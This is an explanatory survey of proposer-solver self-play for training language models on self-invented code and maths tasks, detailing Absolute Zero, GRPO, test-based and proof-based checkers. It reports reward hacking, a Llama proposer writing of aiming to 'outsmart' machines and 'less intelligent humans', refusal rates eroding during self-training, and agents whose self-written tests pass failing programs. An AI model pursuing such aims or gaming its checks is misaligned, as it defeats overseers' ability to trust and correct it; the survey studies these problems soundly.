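# Proposer-solver self-play for reasoning, with and without executable grounding

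## What proposer-solver self-play is and what can check it

Proposer-solver self-play trains a language model on problems that a language model has invented. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a checker decides which attempts count as correct. Training then updates both roles based on the result. Researchers also call the proposer a Challenger or a Conjecturer. Often a single model plays both roles under different instructions, but some systems train two copies of the same starting model side by side. Most of the work so far concerns mathematics and programming, where a final answer is short and either right or wrong.

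Designs differ most in the checker. It can be something outside the model, such as a Python interpreter that runs a program and returns the output, or the model itself, voting among its own answers or grading them. A loop, or part of one, is grounded when its signal comes from something outside the model that the model's own assessments cannot change, and ungrounded when the signal comes only from the model's own outputs.

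### The loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of this kind that uses a Python interpreter. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sets out nearly the same cycle in numbered steps: propose, validate, solve, check and update. The solver's job might be, for example, to predict what a program will output.

1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it. Say the program reverses a word and deletes its vowels, and the input is "grounding".
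2. The executor, a Python interpreter in a sandbox, runs the program. If it crashes, the task goes no further. If it runs, its output becomes the reference answer, here "gndnrg". The rule that decides which tasks get through is the task filter.
3. The solver receives the program and the input, without the output, and works out the answer in several separate attempts, say eight.
4. The checker compares each attempt with the reference answer. The share it marks correct is the solve rate.
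5. Training makes the solver's correct attempts more likely and its wrong ones less likely. The proposer receives a reward of its own, which usually depends on the solve rate, and the cycle starts again with both roles slightly changed.

The interpreter computes the answer to each task, so the proposer does not need to be able to solve it. Writing a program is often easier than working out its output without running it, so a model can generate problems that it mostly gets wrong and still have each attempt graded accurately.

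### How a group of attempts changes the solver

Without the proposer, this kind of training is ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trainer needs tasks and final answers but no worked solutions, because the model writes its own reasoning and the reward depends on whether its final answer matches. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a base model this way, with one simple rule rewarding correct answers and another rewarding the required format. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of this training because it had seen large-scale reinforcement learning lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better.

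The algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1*, and in several proposer-solver systems since, is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares attempts at the same question with one another. If a group of $G$ attempts earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of the eight attempts above are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, and an attempt's advantage is positive only if its reward is above the group's mean. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as making the model's answers more like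 those marked correct and less like the others.

Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in one update. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

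When all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group contributes no gradient apart from the drift penalty, so the solver learns nothing from the task. This is still true of some GRPO variants that change the scale of the advantages. For example, Dr. GRPO, which *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises, drops the division by the standard deviation. With two right attempts and six wrong ones, the right ones would then get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, but the advantages in a unanimous group would still be zero.

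### Why train a proposer

A question provides a training signal only if the solver sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. Human-written questions meet that condition for a while, but as the solver improves, it gets more of them right in all eight attempts, and they drop out of the training signal. Very hard questions also rarely provide a signal, since a solver that succeeds once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. DAPO, a training recipe that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes, discards questions with no successful attempt, which saves computation but doesn't help the solver learn from the hardest ones.

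Writing more problems by hand is slow and expensive. Zhao and colleagues doubt that expert-written sets of questions and answers can keep pace with reasoning models. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) argues that the difficulty and limited number of ordinary prompts hold back the model that trains on them. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that machine-made problems can also run out, because a generator with fixed weights produces a fixed range of tasks, which an improving solver exhausts. They also cite reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than a billion dollars a year on training environments, the interactive tasks on which agents practise.

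A trained proposer is meant to adapt to the solver, ideally by supplying tasks that the solver gets right some of the time and making them harder as the solver improves. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, use the proposer in a more directed way. For each theorem that the solver cannot yet prove, the proposer writes a related but easier one. The hope is that a chain of such steps will lead to a proof of the original.

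### Earlier systems that set their own tasks

The idea is older than language models. Between 1997 and 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber developed agents with two competing modules that suggested experiments to each other in the form of programs and bet on the results. The system ran each experiment and moved reward from the loser to the winner. In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) then proposed searching for a new task together with a modified solver. Each task includes a deterministic procedure that checks whether it has been solved. The search accepts a new task and modified solver only if the old solver fails the task and the modified one solves both it and all earlier tasks. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) called the proposer Alice and the solver Bob. Alice acts in a simulated world and stops, and Bob must then undo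 what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes time $t_A$ and Bob takes $t_B$, Bob's reward is $-\gamma t_B$ and Alice's is $\gamma \max(0, t_B - t_A)$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. Alice therefore does best by choosing the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess and started from random play. After training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and lost none. AlphaZero has no proposer because it trains against a copy of itself, which gets harder to beat as it improves. The rules of chess do all the checking, since they determine which moves are legal and whether the final position is a win, a draw or a loss.

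Sukhbaatar and colleagues used the state of their simulated world as the same kind of check. Alice proposed a task by performing it, so it didn't have to be described in words, and in the repeat version her actions showed that the goal was reachable. The researchers used only worlds that Bob could reverse or the system could reset, partly to avoid having to describe tasks and judge their difficulty.

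Tasks written in ordinary language are hard to check. A model can write a word problem about two trains and leave out the speed of one of them, and the text will still be grammatical. Even if the problem is sound, its answer isn't written down anywhere, and a fluent solution with a slip in the fourth line looks much like a correct one. Many requests have no single right answer, so fixed rules can't check them, as *SCOPE* (2026) observes. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the literature and found that self-play studies cluster in domains where a compiler or symbolic verifier can check the answers.

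### Where grounding can enter

A game's rules determine several things at once that a language-based self-play loop has to handle separately. Pu and colleagues isolate these and switch each one between a grounded and an ungrounded setting.

Execution can check whether a proposed task is valid. In the grounded setting, a program enters the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output on two separate runs. With this filter off, any response that the system can parse enters the pool, including programs that crash or whose output changes from run to run.

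Another is the reference answer. In the word puzzle, suppose five of the eight attempts delete the vowels but don't reverse the word, giving "grndng". Two give the correct "gndnrg", and one gives something else. When attempts are scored against the executor's output, the two correct ones get +1.73. If a majority vote replaces the executor, the most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, meaning it counts as correct because the model produced it most often. The five mistaken attempts then get about +0.77 and the two correct ones about −1.29, so training pushes the solver away from the correct answer. If the five had agreed on the correct string, the vote and the executor would have produced the same update. The harm from voting therefore depends on how often the majority is wrong, and on which tasks.

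A proposer's reward based on the solve rate is grounded if the executor's output decides which attempts are correct. Pu and colleagues tested an ungrounded version that compares the solver's attempts with the output the proposer claimed for its program. A confident mistake by the proposer can then look like a difficult task.

A system can ground its solver's and proposer's rewards to different degrees, which a single label for the whole system can hide. Bailey and colleagues check proofs with the compiler of Lean, a formal language for mathematics, so their solver's reward is fully grounded. Their proposer's reward is only partly grounded because it multiplies a term based on the solve rate by a quality score from a language model.

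The checkers themselves range widely:

| Checker | How it decides | Grounded? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accepts a proof only if every step follows from formal rules | Yes | Bailey and colleagues |
| Executor | Runs a program and compares outputs | Yes | Zhao and colleagues |
| Environment state | Runs a simulated world and tests whether the goal holds | Yes, though the proposer may have written the test | Liu and colleagues |
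| Document | A model grades answers to tasks built on a source text | Partly: the text is external, the grading is not | *SCOPE* |
| Judge | A language model scores the answer without an executable test | No, when the model grades itself | *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* |
| Vote | Rewards agreement among the solver's own attempts | No | R-Zero, a 2025 system; one setting in Pu and colleagues |

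R-Zero uses the vote's most common answer as a pseudo-label, while Pu and colleagues use the vote to reward each attempt with its agreement share, the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. In the word puzzle, under the second method, each attempt in the mistaken majority would receive 0.625 and each of the two correct attempts would receive 0.25.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks checkers by reliability in roughly this order: proof checkers, tests and other forms of execution, learned judges, and the model's own confidence and self-agreement. Proof checkers are sound by construction. Execution is reliable but incomplete, since a wrong program can pass every test that someone thought to write. The less reliable checkers work on a wider range of tasks. A vote among the model's own answers can label any question with a short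 answer, whereas a proof checker needs the whole problem in formal notation. Even a proof checker such as Lean can certify only that a proof is correct, not that the theorem was worth proving.

### The claim under test

A common view is that grounded loops keep improving while ungrounded ones drift or collapse. Chen and colleagues offer a graded version, reporting that systems in their corpus with more reliable checkers tend to show stronger self-improvement. They describe this pattern as qualitative, not a measured law. Liu and colleagues argue that ungrounded loops falter because a model with no outside source cannot pose challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors. Bailey and colleagues state the boldest form of the argument for continued improvement, that in principle nothing bounds the learning of a proposer and solver that improve together. They contrast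 this with practice, where they find that existing language-model systems level off.

A self-play loop can fail by plateauing or by collapsing. In a plateau, training continues but accuracy stops rising on held-out problems, which the loop never trained on. In a collapse, held-out accuracy falls sharply while the training reward stays high or stops carrying information. A grounded loop that plateaus while more compute is still available counts against the first half of the claim, even if it never collapses. An ungrounded loop that keeps improving on held-out problems for as long as a comparable grounded one counts against the second half.

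## Checking answers by running code: the Absolute Zero Reasoner

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a single language model that alternates between proposer and solver, while a Python interpreter checks its work in both roles. Zhao and colleagues released it in May 2025 and presented it later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. A "zero" model goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions. AZR's reinforcement learning also uses no human-written problems, hence "absolute". People still wrote the instructions for each role, the rules for the three kinds of task, and much of the text and code used to train the base model.

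### One program, three kinds of task

Every task starts from a triplet $(p, i, o)$, where $p$ is a program, $i$ an input and $o = p(i)$ the output that the interpreter returns. The solver sees part of the triplet and has to supply the rest. The word puzzle from earlier, which reverses a word and deletes its vowels, works for all three kinds:

```python
def f(word):
    return "".join(c for c in reversed(word) if c not in "aeiou")
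```

In the earlier example, predicting "gndnrg" from the program and the input "grounding" is a deduction task. The solver cannot run the program, so it has to trace it in writing.

In an abduction task, the solver gets the program and the output "gndnrg" and must find an input that produces it. The input "grounding" is correct, but so are "grinding" and the vowel-free "grndng", because the program turns all three into that string. For both deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and one input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output.

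For induction, the system picks a stored program, and the proposer writes ten new inputs for it and a short message to the solver. The interpreter computes the ten outputs. The solver then receives the message and five of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that gives the right output for all ten inputs. A program that merely lists the five visible answers will fail on the hidden inputs, and so will one that has the rule slightly wrong. For example, if a hidden input is "Oslo", the original program returns "lsO" because it deletes only lower-case vowels, while a solver's program that also deletes capital vowels returns "ls".

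The task includes a message because infinitely many programs fit any five pairs. Zhao and colleagues do not restrict its content. In one of their printed examples, the proposer's message describes the puzzle accurately, while in another it contains only an invitation to work out the rule.

### From an identity function to a growing store

The researchers supply a single starting triplet. Its program is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They report that the base model could have started without it.

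Before training, the base model writes new programs and inputs until the system has stored 256 valid triplets, four times the batch size of 64 tasks of each kind. These triplets fill two buffers, one for deduction and one for abduction. The system then uses the same programs to build an induction buffer of equal size.

Each training step has a proposing phase and a solving phase. For a new deduction or abduction task, the system draws six past triplets at random from the matching buffer and puts them in the proposer's prompt as examples, with an instruction to write something different. The prompt describes the task as an "I.Q. test" for a test subject. The proposer must write a function that tracks changing values through several steps and finishes within ten seconds, without using random numbers or dates or reading files.

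Every valid proposal enters a buffer, whatever reward it earns. If the proposer produces fewer than 64 valid tasks of a given kind, the system adds old ones from the buffer to reach 64. A task that was far too easy can therefore be reused as an example for the proposer or an exercise for the solver.

The main settings are a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a sampling temperature of 1.0 and 500 training steps. Each update uses 384 responses, 64 for each combination of role and task type. Wingard, in *reproducing absolute zero*, says that training the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 60 hours on four A800 GPUs, which is modest for work of this kind.

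### What the interpreter checks

A proposed program has to pass three tests. First, it must run on its input without an error and return something. Second, it must not use any of fifteen listed Python modules and functions. Some, such as `subprocess` and `os.environ`, could interfere with the machine running the code, and others, such as `random` and `datetime`, could make the output vary between runs.

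The last test is for determinism. Zhao and colleagues define a deterministic program as one that, for every input, gives the same output each time it runs. No finite number of runs can establish that, so they run the program twice on the proposed input and reject the program if the outputs differ. Without such a test, a solver could reason perfectly and still be marked wrong because the reference answer came from a run with different random values.

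Running a program twice does not catch all nondeterminism. A program that returned one of two values with equal probability would pass half the time, though the ban on random modules makes such programs rare. The ban does not close a second, small gap, which arises because the published code makes both calls within one Python session. Python can order a set of words differently each time it starts, but it keeps the same order within a session. A program that turns such a set into a list would therefore pass the test, even though its reference answer depended on the session.

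The interpreter checks the solver's answers by value instead of comparing text. For deduction, it evaluates the predicted and reference outputs and tests whether they are equal in Python, so the set `{1, 2, 3}` matches `{3, 1, 2}` and `0.5` matches `1/2`. For abduction, it runs the original program on the solver's input and compares the result with the given output, which is why "grinding" counts. For induction, it runs the solver's program on the stored inputs. In the word puzzle, a program that deleted the vowels before reversing, rather than after, would get full marks.

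### The two rewards

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The current model attempts each new task eight times, which gives an estimated solve rate $s$, and the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the required format, and −1 for a response that breaks the format. The format requires the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The proposer also gets −1 for breaking the format, and Zhao and colleagues count a proposal as well formatted only if it passes all the validity tests. The proposer therefore gets −1 for a program that crashes, but is not penalized for a valid program from which the solver learns nothing.

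For the word puzzle, the rewards would be as follows, if every wrong answer is at least in the right format:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Solve rate | Proposer's reward | Solver's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.8125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this rule as favouring moderate difficulty. Taken literally, it favours the hardest task that the solver ever gets right: one success in eight earns the proposer 0.875, while four in eight earn only 0.5. But the solve rate is an estimate from eight attempts, and this pulls the target back towards the middle. If the solver's true chance of success is $q$, all eight attempts fail with probability $(1-q)^8$, and the proposer then gets nothing. Its expected reward works out as

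$$(1 - q) - (1 - q)^8$$

The average reward peaks at about 0.65, when the solver succeeds roughly 26% of the time. It falls to 0.50 for a task the solver gets right half the time, and to 0.29 for one it gets right 5% of the time. More attempts per task would move the peak towards harder tasks, so the choice of eight attempts helps determine which difficulty the reward favours.

### Six baselines in place of one

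GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, compares several attempts at the same question. AZR trains on only one attempt per task, because the eight attempts above serve to estimate the solve rate. It therefore needs something else to compare each reward with, and it uses the other responses in the batch that have the same role and task type. With two roles and three task types, there are six groups, each with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

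$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}}$$

Zhao and colleagues call this Task-Relative REINFORCE++. The original REINFORCE++ uses one mean for the whole batch, which here would mix rewards that are not comparable. For example, the proposer can never earn more than 0.875, while a good solver often earns 1. And if deduction were easier than induction, an ordinary deduction answer would score above the mean just because of its type.

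Suppose 40 of the 64 deduction attempts in a batch are correct and the other 24 are wrong but well formatted. The mean reward is 0.4375 and the standard deviation is about 0.726, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The model update then uses the clipped objective given earlier, without the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Because of this, a correct answer to a question that the solver always gets right still gets a positive advantage in AZR, as long as other deduction attempts in the batch fail. Under GRPO, its advantage would be zero. AZR therefore relies more on the proposer's reward to keep easy tasks from filling the batch.

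### Results from different starting points

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which resembles the triplet tasks. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages. Most runs started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, or its Coder versions, which had extra pretraining on code.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
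|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Most of the Coder-7B model's improvement was in mathematics, although it practised only on code. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, and its coding score rose from 56.6 to 61.6.

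The paper mainly compares this model's score of 50.4 with the 48.6 of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier "zero" model of the same size, which learned from 57,000 human-sourced problems in mathematics and science. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and AZR scores only 46.8 when it starts from the same model. The Coder version's lead also comes entirely from coding, where it scores 61.6 against 55.6, while in mathematics it is behind, at 39.1 against 41.6. Before any self-play, Coder-7B already scored 56.6 in coding, a point more than Open-Reasoner-Zero did after training. So the results support only the narrower claim that self-play on invented code tasks comes close to training on a large set of human problems, and passes it with a better starting model.

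AceCoder is a fairer comparison. Its developers trained the same Coder-7B model on 22,000 coding problems, and the better of their two versions scores 44.3, about six points below AZR. Most of that gap is in mathematics. AZR's training on code raised Coder-7B's mathematics score by 15.2 points, three or four times the gains of 3.6 and 4.6 points in two models trained from Coder-7B on human coding data. Zhao and colleagues report a larger contrast because they average those two models with four others, for a mean gain of only 0.65 points. But the other four started from instruction-tuned models that were already good at mathematics and had less to gain.

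Some individual scores depend on very few questions. AIME, an American competition for strong school students, has 30 questions a year in the versions used here, so each is worth 3.3 points. Coder-7B's rise from 6.7 to 20.0 on AIME 2024 means six correct answers instead of two. The model answered each question only once, so luck was not averaged out. One AIME question changes the overall score by nearly 0.3 points, which matters for differences of one or two points but hardly for a gain of ten.

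Zhao and colleagues see the larger gains at larger sizes as a good sign for scaling, but the trend is weaker for the plain Qwen models. The plain 14B model's average, calculated in the same way from their published scores, rises from 42.1 before training to 50.1 after. This gain of 8.0 is barely more than the 7.0 at 7B. The Coder models' starting scores are also odd, because before training the 14B version scores lower in mathematics than the 7B version, 20.2 against 23.9, and answers no AIME question correctly. It seems unlikely that the larger model is worse at mathematics. It may fail more often to finish with an answer that the grader can read, and almost any reinforcement learning would help with that. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model, trained on about a million human and synthetic examples, scores 46.7, almost exactly what AZR reaches from the same base.

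Llama-3.1-8B gained much less, improving by 3.2 points to 19.2 with AZR. A version trained on 8,500 human mathematics problems reached 20.5. Wingard points to reports that Qwen models improve even when their rewards are spurious, which makes results on other model families more informative than another Qwen run. The gain on this one Llama model supports the claim that the method works in general, but only weakly.

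On tests that resemble the training tasks, such as predicting a program's output, the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model appeared to plateau. The runs lasted 500 steps, which is enough to show that grounded self-play improves a model for a while, but not that the improvement continues indefinitely. Chae, Alam and Rastogi, in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, later found that the model without self-play training catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts at each problem.

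### Which parts earn their keep

To find out what each component adds, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time, using the plain 7B model throughout:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No past examples in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
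| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Base model, no training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |

Training the proposer contributes surprisingly little. Leaving it out lowers the score by 1.4 points, so a system that trains only the solver keeps 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained. The table gives one score for each version with no measure of spread, and 1.4 points is equivalent to about five AIME questions, so the true effect could be close to zero or much larger.

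Even when the proposer isn't trained for its own role, it changes as the solver learns, because AZR uses one model for both roles. It also still sees six past examples, and its programs must still run in the interpreter. But this version has no reward for proposing tasks of the right difficulty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for two roles at once may cause interference, which would partly cancel the benefit of better tasks. Whatever the reason, most of the benefit in this system comes from a supply of varied, checkable tasks, which counts against the idea that training the proposer to track the solver's ability drives the improvement.

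Without past examples, the proposer works from a fixed prompt and the overall score drops by 3.0 points, about twice the drop from leaving the proposer untrained. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the tasks are then less varied. Removing induction tasks lowers the score just as much, but training on deduction alone, the simplest version, still gives half of the full gain.

Several changes did not help. The researchers tried a fourth kind of task, in which the solver predicts what error a program will raise, and extra rewards for complexity and variety, but saw no noticeable improvement. They also tried filling the first buffer with exercises from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews. Coding scores started higher but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended up lower. When they favoured recent tasks in choosing the proposer's examples, they saw signs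 of possible collapse, so they went back to drawing from the whole buffer. This result bears on the claim that grounding prevents collapse, because the interpreter was still checking every answer and only the selection of old tasks shown to the proposer had changed.

An outside attempt to rebuild AZR shows how much can depend on task format. For a course project, Wingard and two teammates spent about five days on a version with a 3B model and one narrow family of number problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 rounds. But the proposer rarely produced a correctly formatted task until round 180, and whenever it failed, the system used problems prepared in advance, so most of the gain came from ordinary training on these problems. When the proposer finally learned the format, held-out accuracy dipped.

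### The "uh-oh moment"

While devising a new task as proposer at step 132 of the Llama run, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying passages from the Llama model and conclude that such systems still need oversight. The proposer's instructions ask for a puzzle that will challenge a test subject, so the sentence may just be an exaggerated restatement of them.

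*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) later measured how often three instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, refused harmful requests during 500 steps of self-training. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% under both methods tested, one of which was Absolute Zero. Most of the drop occurred in the first 200 steps.

Self-play itself may not be the main cause. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) collected the problems that a Qwen coder model had solved correctly during Absolute Zero training, then trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate those solutions. The copy gave safe responses 52.25% of the time, against 63.5% for the model that had gone through self-play. The paper also found no sign that bad examples in the self-generated data were responsible. A simpler explanation that fits both studies is that the reward covers only whether code tasks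 are valid, suitably hard and correctly solved, so nothing in it preserves the habit of refusing unsafe requests.

### A definite answer, but to what?

Running the code gives every AZR task a definite answer. An answer marked correct fits the program, except in the rare case where a nondeterministic program passes the determinism test.

The interpreter does not check whether a task is worth setting. One abduction task that Zhao and colleagues print as an example passes every validity test the system applies. Its long comments describe rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list using "hill-climbing patterns", but the code uses only the list's length and never reads its items, so any list of twenty items produces the required output. Working this out takes some arithmetic, but none of the reconstruction that the comments describe.

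Other programs contained their own answers in global variables, which the solver could read. Removing these variables made performance worse, so Zhao and colleagues left them in. They suggest that the solver may still learn something by reasoning toward an answer it can already see. Removing comments also hurt performance, perhaps because comments were the proposer's only way to give the solver hints that made very hard programs solvable.

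AZR separates useful tasks from useless ones only by their solve rate, which is a coarse measure. It identifies programs that the solver always gets right, but not why the solver fails on others. If the solver fails six of eight attempts at a task, the proposer earns 0.75, whether the task needs a new idea or involves multiplying a long row of numbers without a mistake.

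## Choosing an external checker: tests, proof checkers and environment states

The Python interpreter can compute AZR's reference answers because every AZR task concerns a particular program. Most programming tasks start from a description of what the code should do, such as "sort this list". An interpreter can run a proposed solution, but somebody has to supply the test that decides whether the output is right. When comparing external checkers, it helps to ask whether a wrong answer can pass and who wrote the test.

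### Soundness and false positives

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the result with an expected value. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, give three such tests for a sorting function: `[1,2,3]` must stay as it is, an empty list must stay empty, and `[3,2,2,1]` must become `[1,2,2,3]`. This function passes all three:

```python
def sort(arr):
    if arr and arr[0] > arr[-1]:
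        return arr[::-1]
    return arr
```

It only reverses the list when the first item is larger than the last. Given `[2,1,3]`, it returns `[2,1,3]`.

A wrong answer that a checker accepts is a false positive. For a task $x$, let $Y_x$ be the set of correct programs and $Z_x$ the set that the checker accepts. The checker is sound if $Z_x \subseteq Y_x$ for every task, meaning it has no false positives, and complete if $Y_x \subseteq Z_x$ for every task, meaning it accepts every correct program. The three sorting tests accept every correct sorting function, but they are unsound because they also accept some incorrect ones. Adding tests can shrink $Z_x$, but any finite set of tests leaves most inputs untried.

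In training, a false positive earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the solver becomes more likely to write functions like the one above.

### Tests that the model writes for itself

In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had one model, Llama 3.1 8B, write both the solutions and the tests. Their system, Sol-Ver, prompts the model to invent programming problems inspired by snippets of open-source code. The model writes several solutions to each problem. It also writes test inputs and works out the expected output for each input several times, keeping the most common result.

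Python then runs the solutions on the tests. If at least one solution passes every test, the system treats that solution and the tests as correct. This happened for 45% of the problems in the first round. The model trains on these solutions and tests, first by imitating them and then by learning to prefer them to failed solutions and to the expected outputs that lost the vote.

Here the interpreter checks only whether two things written by the same model agree. A disagreement does not show which one is wrong, and both may agree because they rest on the same misreading of the problem. One printed problem is to convert a number of seconds to whole minutes. For 3,781 seconds, the first-round test had 3 as the expected answer and the second-round test had 61. The right answer, 63, appeared only in the third round, so a correct solution would have failed the earlier tests.

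| Percentage | Before | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, MBPP | 38.6 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| Problems solved, LiveCodeBench | 18.2 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| Expected outputs correct, MBPP | 42.7 | 49.5 | 51.8 |
| Expected outputs correct, LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 37.1 | 41.5 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, MBPP | 12.8 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, LiveCodeBench | 20.8 | 19.3 | 18.6 |

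MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests. The model improved at both solving problems and writing tests, but most of the gain in solving came in the first round. After three rounds, its tests still accepted nearly one in five wrong solutions on LiveCodeBench.

Requiring a solution to pass every test helped contain the errors. When Lin and colleagues also accepted solutions that passed only some tests, the number of training pairs rose from 12,525 to 25,525, but the score on MBPP fell to 36.0, below that of the untrained model.

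*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that can keep rewriting their tests. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari games, and revised both the programs and their tests over ten rounds. The models' weights never changed, so this is not proposer-solver training, but it isolates the same weakness. The researchers scored the final programs on games that the agents could not see.

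All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the 35 programs did worse on the hidden games than random play. Six of those were Pong programs that lost every point and scored −21, barely below random play's −20.7. Others fell further behind, such as GPT-5.5's Seaquest program, which scored 0, compared with 68.4 for random play, despite getting full marks on its own tests. Some of the gap between self-scores and hidden-game results arose because the hidden games behaved slightly differently from those the agents practised on, for example by sometimes repeating an action.

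Stricter rules for self-testing did not fix the problem. On Breakout, requiring that tests only become stronger lowered the final score for four of six models, as did requiring each new program to beat a trivial one. A hidden audit worked better. The system compared each new program with the current one on a fixed set of games, kept the current one if the new one was clearly worse, and told the agent only whether it had accepted the change.

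In a trial with four models and equal numbers of proposals, the audit raised the average Breakout score from 7.7 to 15.4. But a version that used the agent's own tests to decide when to keep the old program averaged 13.9. So most of the benefit in that trial came from being able to reject a bad revision, and the outside test added less.

### Proofs that cover every input

Wilf and colleagues replace tests with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. In their system, Propose, Solve, Verify (PSV), a task is a formal specification with preconditions, which define the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which define what the output must satisfy. For example, if the task is to find the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list is not empty. The postconditions are that the result is at least as large as every item and equal to one of them.

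Verus converts the program and the specification into logical conditions, which an automated solver tries to prove. If the solver succeeds, the program meets the specification for every permitted input, assuming Verus has no bugs. The reversing function above could not pass a proper sorting specification, because it does not sort `[2,1,3]`, which is a permitted input.

Verus is sound but incomplete. No general method can accept every correct program in a language like Rust and reject every incorrect one, so Verus rejects some correct programs unless they include extra proof hints. A typical hint is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. In the example, the invariant is that the current maximum is at least as large as every item seen so far. The solver has to write these hints as well as the program.

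Because Verus fails to prove some correct programs, GRPO would push the solver away from them. Wilf and colleagues therefore used rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only the accepted solutions.

Their solver is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coder model, and the loop starts from a set of existing specifications. In each iteration, the solver attempts every specification ten times. The system keeps at most one accepted solution per specification and trains a fresh copy of the original model on the collection. It also sorts the specifications by solve rate:

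| Label | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 or more |
| Medium | From 0.2 up to 0.8 |
| Hard | Above 0 but below 0.2 |
| Impossible | 0 |

The proposer's weights stay fixed. Its prompt contains twelve specifications, three with each label, and an instruction to write a new one at a stated difficulty. As the solver improves, the labels and examples change, so the proposer adapts without training. The system removes duplicates and discards specifications that do not compile. Only 47.7% of the unique proposals compile, so without this check the solver would need 2.1 times as much compute for its attempts, with no benefit.

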